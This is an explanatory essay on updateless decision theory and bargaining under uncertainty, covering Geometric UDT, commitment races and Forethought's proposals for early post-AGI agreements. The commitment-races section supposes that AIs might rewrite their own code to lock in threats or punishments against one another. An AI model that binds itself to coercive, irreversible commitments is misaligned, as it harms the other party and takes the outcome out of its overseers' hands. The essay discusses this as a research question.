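Many philosophers think that ordinary Bayesian theory can't handle new possibilities, because it would need a catch-all such as "something else happens", which they consider defective. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the theory can handle them well. Whichever side is right about belief, a fixed weight already works as a catch-all in an agreement. Ann and Ben can use it to decide what to do in a situation they never imagined, provided they can tell how much each option is worth to them. But the weight doesn't show whether they would have chosen it if they had imagined the situation.

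### Learning weakens a commitment

An agent that revises its prior may lose some of what it gained by committing. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, argues that this conflict between learning and strategic advantage is unavoidable.

Suppose Omega might offer you a mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. As long as you don't know the digit, paying if you lose is part of a good gamble. If you learn it and let it affect your choice, you will refuse to pay when you have lost, so Omega will give you nothing when you have won. This gives you a reason not to learn the digit, but you might need it for something else. The same is true of many other facts.

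Soto argues that you can't avoid the conflict by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, they have already influenced you, and if it doesn't, you are being updateless about them. You could avoid the conflict if you knew exactly when each fact would be useful. For example, if you needed the digit only to answer a quiz question, you could commit to using it for nothing else. People rarely know this much about their future.

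One reader objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. This is right for an agent that can choose in advance how to respond to everything it might learn. Soto's argument applies to agents that can't do this. When they follow their earlier self's wishes, they rely on beliefs that self formed when it knew very little.

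Soto notes that there are many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. A fixed μ is one of them, because Ann and Ben ignore who was lucky when they decide how much each person counts, but use everything else they learn. If they later find a way to make every prize worth twice as much, each expects 10 with a μ of 1 and 5.5 from bargaining after the flip. The conflict is more serious when the news is relevant to the weight itself, as it is with the coin from the joke shop.

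### Bargaining between guesses about what you value

Demski's later proposal, *Geometric UDT*, is meant to protect an agent from its own prior by giving every hypothesis about its values a place in a bargain. We saw it earlier in the example of an AI that doesn't yet know whether humans value rainbows (worth 100 per world) or puppies (worth 90).

If humans care only about the world they actually live in, UDT recommends following the evidence, which has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. The difficulty comes from what Demski calls "nosy neighbours", hypotheses on which people also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. For example, someone might run a detailed simulation of the other case, and people might care about what happens in it.

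In the earlier example, each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight. Always making rainbows is then worth 100, so UDT ranks it above following the evidence, but the Nash bargain is still to follow the evidence.

We can now check why the bargain stays there. Let r be the share of the rainbow-valuing world that the AI fills with rainbows, and s the share of the puppy-valuing world that it fills with rainbows. The AI fills the rest of each world with puppies. The policy is then worth

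100(r + s) on the rainbow hypothesis, and 90(2 − r − s) on the puppy hypothesis.

Both values depend only on the total r + s. An AI that follows the evidence has r = 1 and s = 0, so its policy is worth 100 on one hypothesis and 90 on the other. A total above 1 is worse on the puppy hypothesis, and a total below 1 is worse on the rainbow hypothesis.

Bargaining changes the AI's policy only if the hypotheses have something to trade. Suppose each product is three times as valuable when the AI makes it in the other hypothesis's world. If the AI fills the puppy world with rainbows and the rainbow world with puppies, the policy is worth 300 on the rainbow hypothesis and 270 on the puppy hypothesis, instead of 100 and 90. Ann and Ben make the same kind of swap.

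### Is it wrong to make only rainbows?

A reader of *Geometric UDT* thought that, on these assumptions, the AI should make only rainbows. If people care equally about both worlds whichever hypothesis is true, there is no point in finding out which world they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The reader thought this seems wrong only because real people, unlike those in the example, want to follow a good process for working out their values and don't treat each candidate as a bet.

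Demski replied that it depends on what the 50-50 split represents. If humans really are half in favour of rainbows and half in favour of puppies, the AI should make only rainbows. But if they have definite values and don't know what they are, making only rainbows could be an avoidable catastrophe. Demski argued that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are.

This is true if we compare Geometric UDT with an AI that updates, since no hypothesis does worse under the bargain, but not if we compare it with making only rainbows. If humans value rainbows, the bargain gives them 100 less, and if they value puppies, it gives them 90 more. Someone who accepts the even odds and the utilities should therefore expect to lose 5 by choosing the bargain. Demski came close to conceding this in an earlier draft, posted along with the reply, which said that the value of matching the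 AI's values to ours depends on our not being nosy.

The comparison with Ann and Ben is also limited, because Ben would lose by a deal that gave everything to Ann and so would refuse it, while a false hypothesis about human values loses nothing when the AI ignores it. The reason to bargain is therefore to insure against a bad prior, and this reason is strongest when the people who set the prior don't trust it.

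The rule also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that whatever is good on one is equally bad on the other. If a policy is better on every other hypothesis but makes no difference to this pair, the whole Nash product is zero. A large improvement then gets the same score as no improvement. Demski agreed with a reader that ignoring the pair would be a Pareto improvement.

If an AI considers a very wide range of hypotheses, every one might have an exact opposite, and then no Pareto improvements would exist. Demski suggests that the bargain might then have to cover only a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values. But choosing the coalition would require another judgment of the kind the bargain was supposed to make unnecessary.

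### Racing to commit first

When an agreement made early is worth more, each party may also be tempted to commit to its own terms before the other has a say. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses this for agents who choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a demand if refusing would be worse, even if the other party created the situation on purpose. It also makes demands whenever it expects the other to give in.

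Suppose Ann and Ben are about to agree on a μ of 1 for the fair coin, which gives each an expected 5. Ann could announce that she will accept only a deal in which she always gets her prize after heads and has a 40% chance of getting it after tails. That deal would give her an expected 5.2 and Ben an expected 3. If he can't change her mind, he should accept, because waiting gives him only 2.75.

But Ben can make the same kind of demand. If each commits before hearing from the other, they reach no agreement before the flip, and each expects 2.75. Holding out is better for Ann than being willing to give in if she thinks Ben is more than about 56% likely to give in. By holding out, she risks most of the benefit of an early agreement for an extra 0.2. If both have also vowed never to bargain with anyone who refused their terms, they both get nothing.

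Timing matters in the race to commit only because it affects what each party knows about the other when it commits. Ann wants Ben to learn of her demand before he makes his own, and she would rather not learn of his. Ben wants the reverse, so both have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When heads has a probability of 95% and failing to reach a deal is worth 0, Nash's rule gives Ann 7.25 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her 5.76. Two parties who each wanted only what they considered fair could therefore end up in a fight.

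People are partly protected from such mistakes because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, toddlers can't carry out such threats, but an AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this will be a serious problem, but thinks it deserves much more attention.

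*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that open-minded updatelessness can undo a commitment that an agent made only because it hadn't thought of some other fair rule. However, the agent still has an incentive to keep the other party's demand from influencing its own.

*Responses* also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's procedure for parties who disagree about what is fair. Each party starts from the outcome it considers fair, such as 100 for each. If the other disagrees, the party making the offer proposes an outcome that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two sides' offers should eventually meet at a deal that is somewhat wasteful but much better than a fight. Neither party gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

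Both parties have to take part, and one may refuse if it expects the other to back down without the procedure, because a safe fallback would encourage the other to ask for more. Another proposal is to keep all commitments tentative until a fixed date and let each party secretly withdraw its own before then. Announcing a commitment early would then put less pressure on the other side, which could not be sure the commitment was final.

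### Agreeing before the outcome of an AI transition is known

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses a much larger version of Ann and Ben's choice. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Forethought points out that some good deals are possible only while both parties are uncertain. Such deals could be lost if society puts off lasting decisions until after a possible intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress. Many people think society should wait because we will understand much more by then. Forethought considers three kinds of deal, none of which depends on the parties disagreeing about the odds.

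The first kind is about who gets the larger share. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so they care about how many times larger their resources become. Each values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, but they could agree to take 5,000 each.

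The surplus from a deal is the total of 10,000 minus the guaranteed amounts the two sides would accept instead of the gamble. It shrinks as one side becomes the favourite.

| The favourite's chance of winning | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Forethought argues that both sides should expect the surplus to shrink if they wait, whatever the odds are now. If they share their information and update properly, they can't expect the odds to move in any particular direction. But a move away from even odds shrinks the surplus more than an equal move toward even odds increases it, so its expected value falls. The side that is ahead may want to hold out for better terms, and the other side can offer it more to agree now. Galanis (2019) similarly shows that when people share risks and the total they have to divide is certain, public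 information never helps them and can hurt them.

With logarithmic utilities, dividing the resources equally corresponds to a weight μ of 1. Suppose the two powers wait until news makes one of them a 90% favourite, then apply Nash's rule with the race as the disagreement point. The favourite gets about 8,850 units and the other gets 1,150, so the weight on the weaker side falls to 0.13. Before the news, when either could become the favourite, each values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 3,190 units. This is considerably worse for both than agreeing to an equal split before the news, but still much better than no agreement.

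The second kind of deal is about how much there will be. Suppose two people will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. One doesn't mind risk, and the other is cautious, with logarithmic utility. The cautious person can promise to give the other 30 units if they have 100 each, in return for 8 if they have 10 each. This raises the other person's expected holdings from 55 units to 66. For the cautious person, it is as good as raising a guaranteed amount from 31.6 units to 35.5.

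The third kind is about what turns out to matter morally. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some moral theory is correct, and that resources can do 100 times as much good if it is. Two people each have 50 units, and only the first cares about doing good. The second can promise to give the first all 50 of their units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of the first person's units if it isn't. This raises the expected good that the first person can do from 545 to about 1,040, and the second person's expected holdings from 50 to 50.4. They would need a way to decide whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests that they could agree in advance on a future AI model and the question to ask it.

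The gain from such a trade is limited. With only one trading partner of equal wealth, the moral person can at most double their wealth if the theory is correct. In a large market they could multiply it by up to about ten, because the theory has a one in ten chance of being correct.

### What could go wrong with an early deal

One problem is enforcement, since no court can make a great power hand over half of what it has won. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace so that neither can gain a decisive lead, install AI systems that would penalise their own side for breaking the deal, or jointly build a force to uphold it. It is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Private deals are hard to secure for a different reason. Courts generally won't enforce promises to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can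 put a windfall in escrow before they have it.

Forethought worries most that people will make lasting decisions before they are wise enough. They may later see that the deal was foolish even given what they could have known, which is worse than losing a fair gamble, where everyone knows that somebody will lose. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

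Several safeguards could reduce this risk. Society could require people to show that they understand a deal before making it, limit the share of future resources that anyone can commit, to 10% for instance, or restrict what people do with the resources they win. An impartial judge, perhaps an AI, could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. Forethought favours gradually allowing the most promising deals. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states, which it also considers the hardest to achieve. It accepts that each of its safeguards would let through some bad deals or block some good ones.

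### When agreeing early is worth it, and what an escape clause costs

Suppose there is a probability m that Ann and Ben's early agreement rests on a mistake so serious that the agreement is worth nothing to either of them, and that they would avoid the mistake by bargaining after the flip. They expect 5(1 − m) from agreeing early and 2.75 from waiting, so agreeing early is better as long as m is below 45%. If they had less to gain from an early deal, a smaller risk of error would make waiting better.

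An escape clause can make an early agreement worthwhile even when the risk of a mistake is higher. Suppose the loser always claims after the flip that the agreement was a mistake, and a judge decides whether to cancel it. The judge cancels 80% of the mistaken agreements, but also 20% of the sound ones. After a cancellation, Ann and Ben bargain again.

| Chance of a serious mistake | Agree early, no escape | Agree early, with a judge | Wait |
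|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.55 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 4.50 | 4.32 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 3.50 | 3.85 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.38 | 2.75 |

The clause is worth having if the chance of a mistake is above about 17%. Below that, the parties lose more from wrongly cancelled agreements than they save by escaping bad ones. If the judge cancelled every agreement that the loser regretted, the parties would always bargain again after the flip and gain nothing by agreeing early.

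The judge therefore has to ignore who won and ask whether the agreement was reasonable given what Ann and Ben could have known when they made it. Open-minded updateless agents ask themselves a similar question. People can still disagree about the answer, because there may be several reasonable estimates of how likely an overlooked possibility was.

An expiry date doesn't need a judge, but it can reduce what both parties expect to gain. Suppose one flip decides who can enjoy the large prize every week for a year. If the agreement lasts only six months, each party expects an average of 3.88 a week instead of 5, because they will bargain from unequal positions in the second half. Forethought adds that parties who know a deal is about to end may race for the strongest position in the next round, which could make the original deal collapse. But the parties may be willing to sign only because the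 deal has a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove to be.

How much the parties lose by capping their agreement depends on how they feel about risk. If Ann and Ben apply their agreement to only 10% of the prizes and bargain over the rest after the flip, they keep only a tenth of the gain, and each expects 2.98. With the same cap, the two great powers would still get most of the benefit of agreeing early, because the first units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing. If the winner has to hand over only 10% of its resources, it keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. Before they know who will win, that prospect is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 5,000 from an equal split and 100 from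 no deal.
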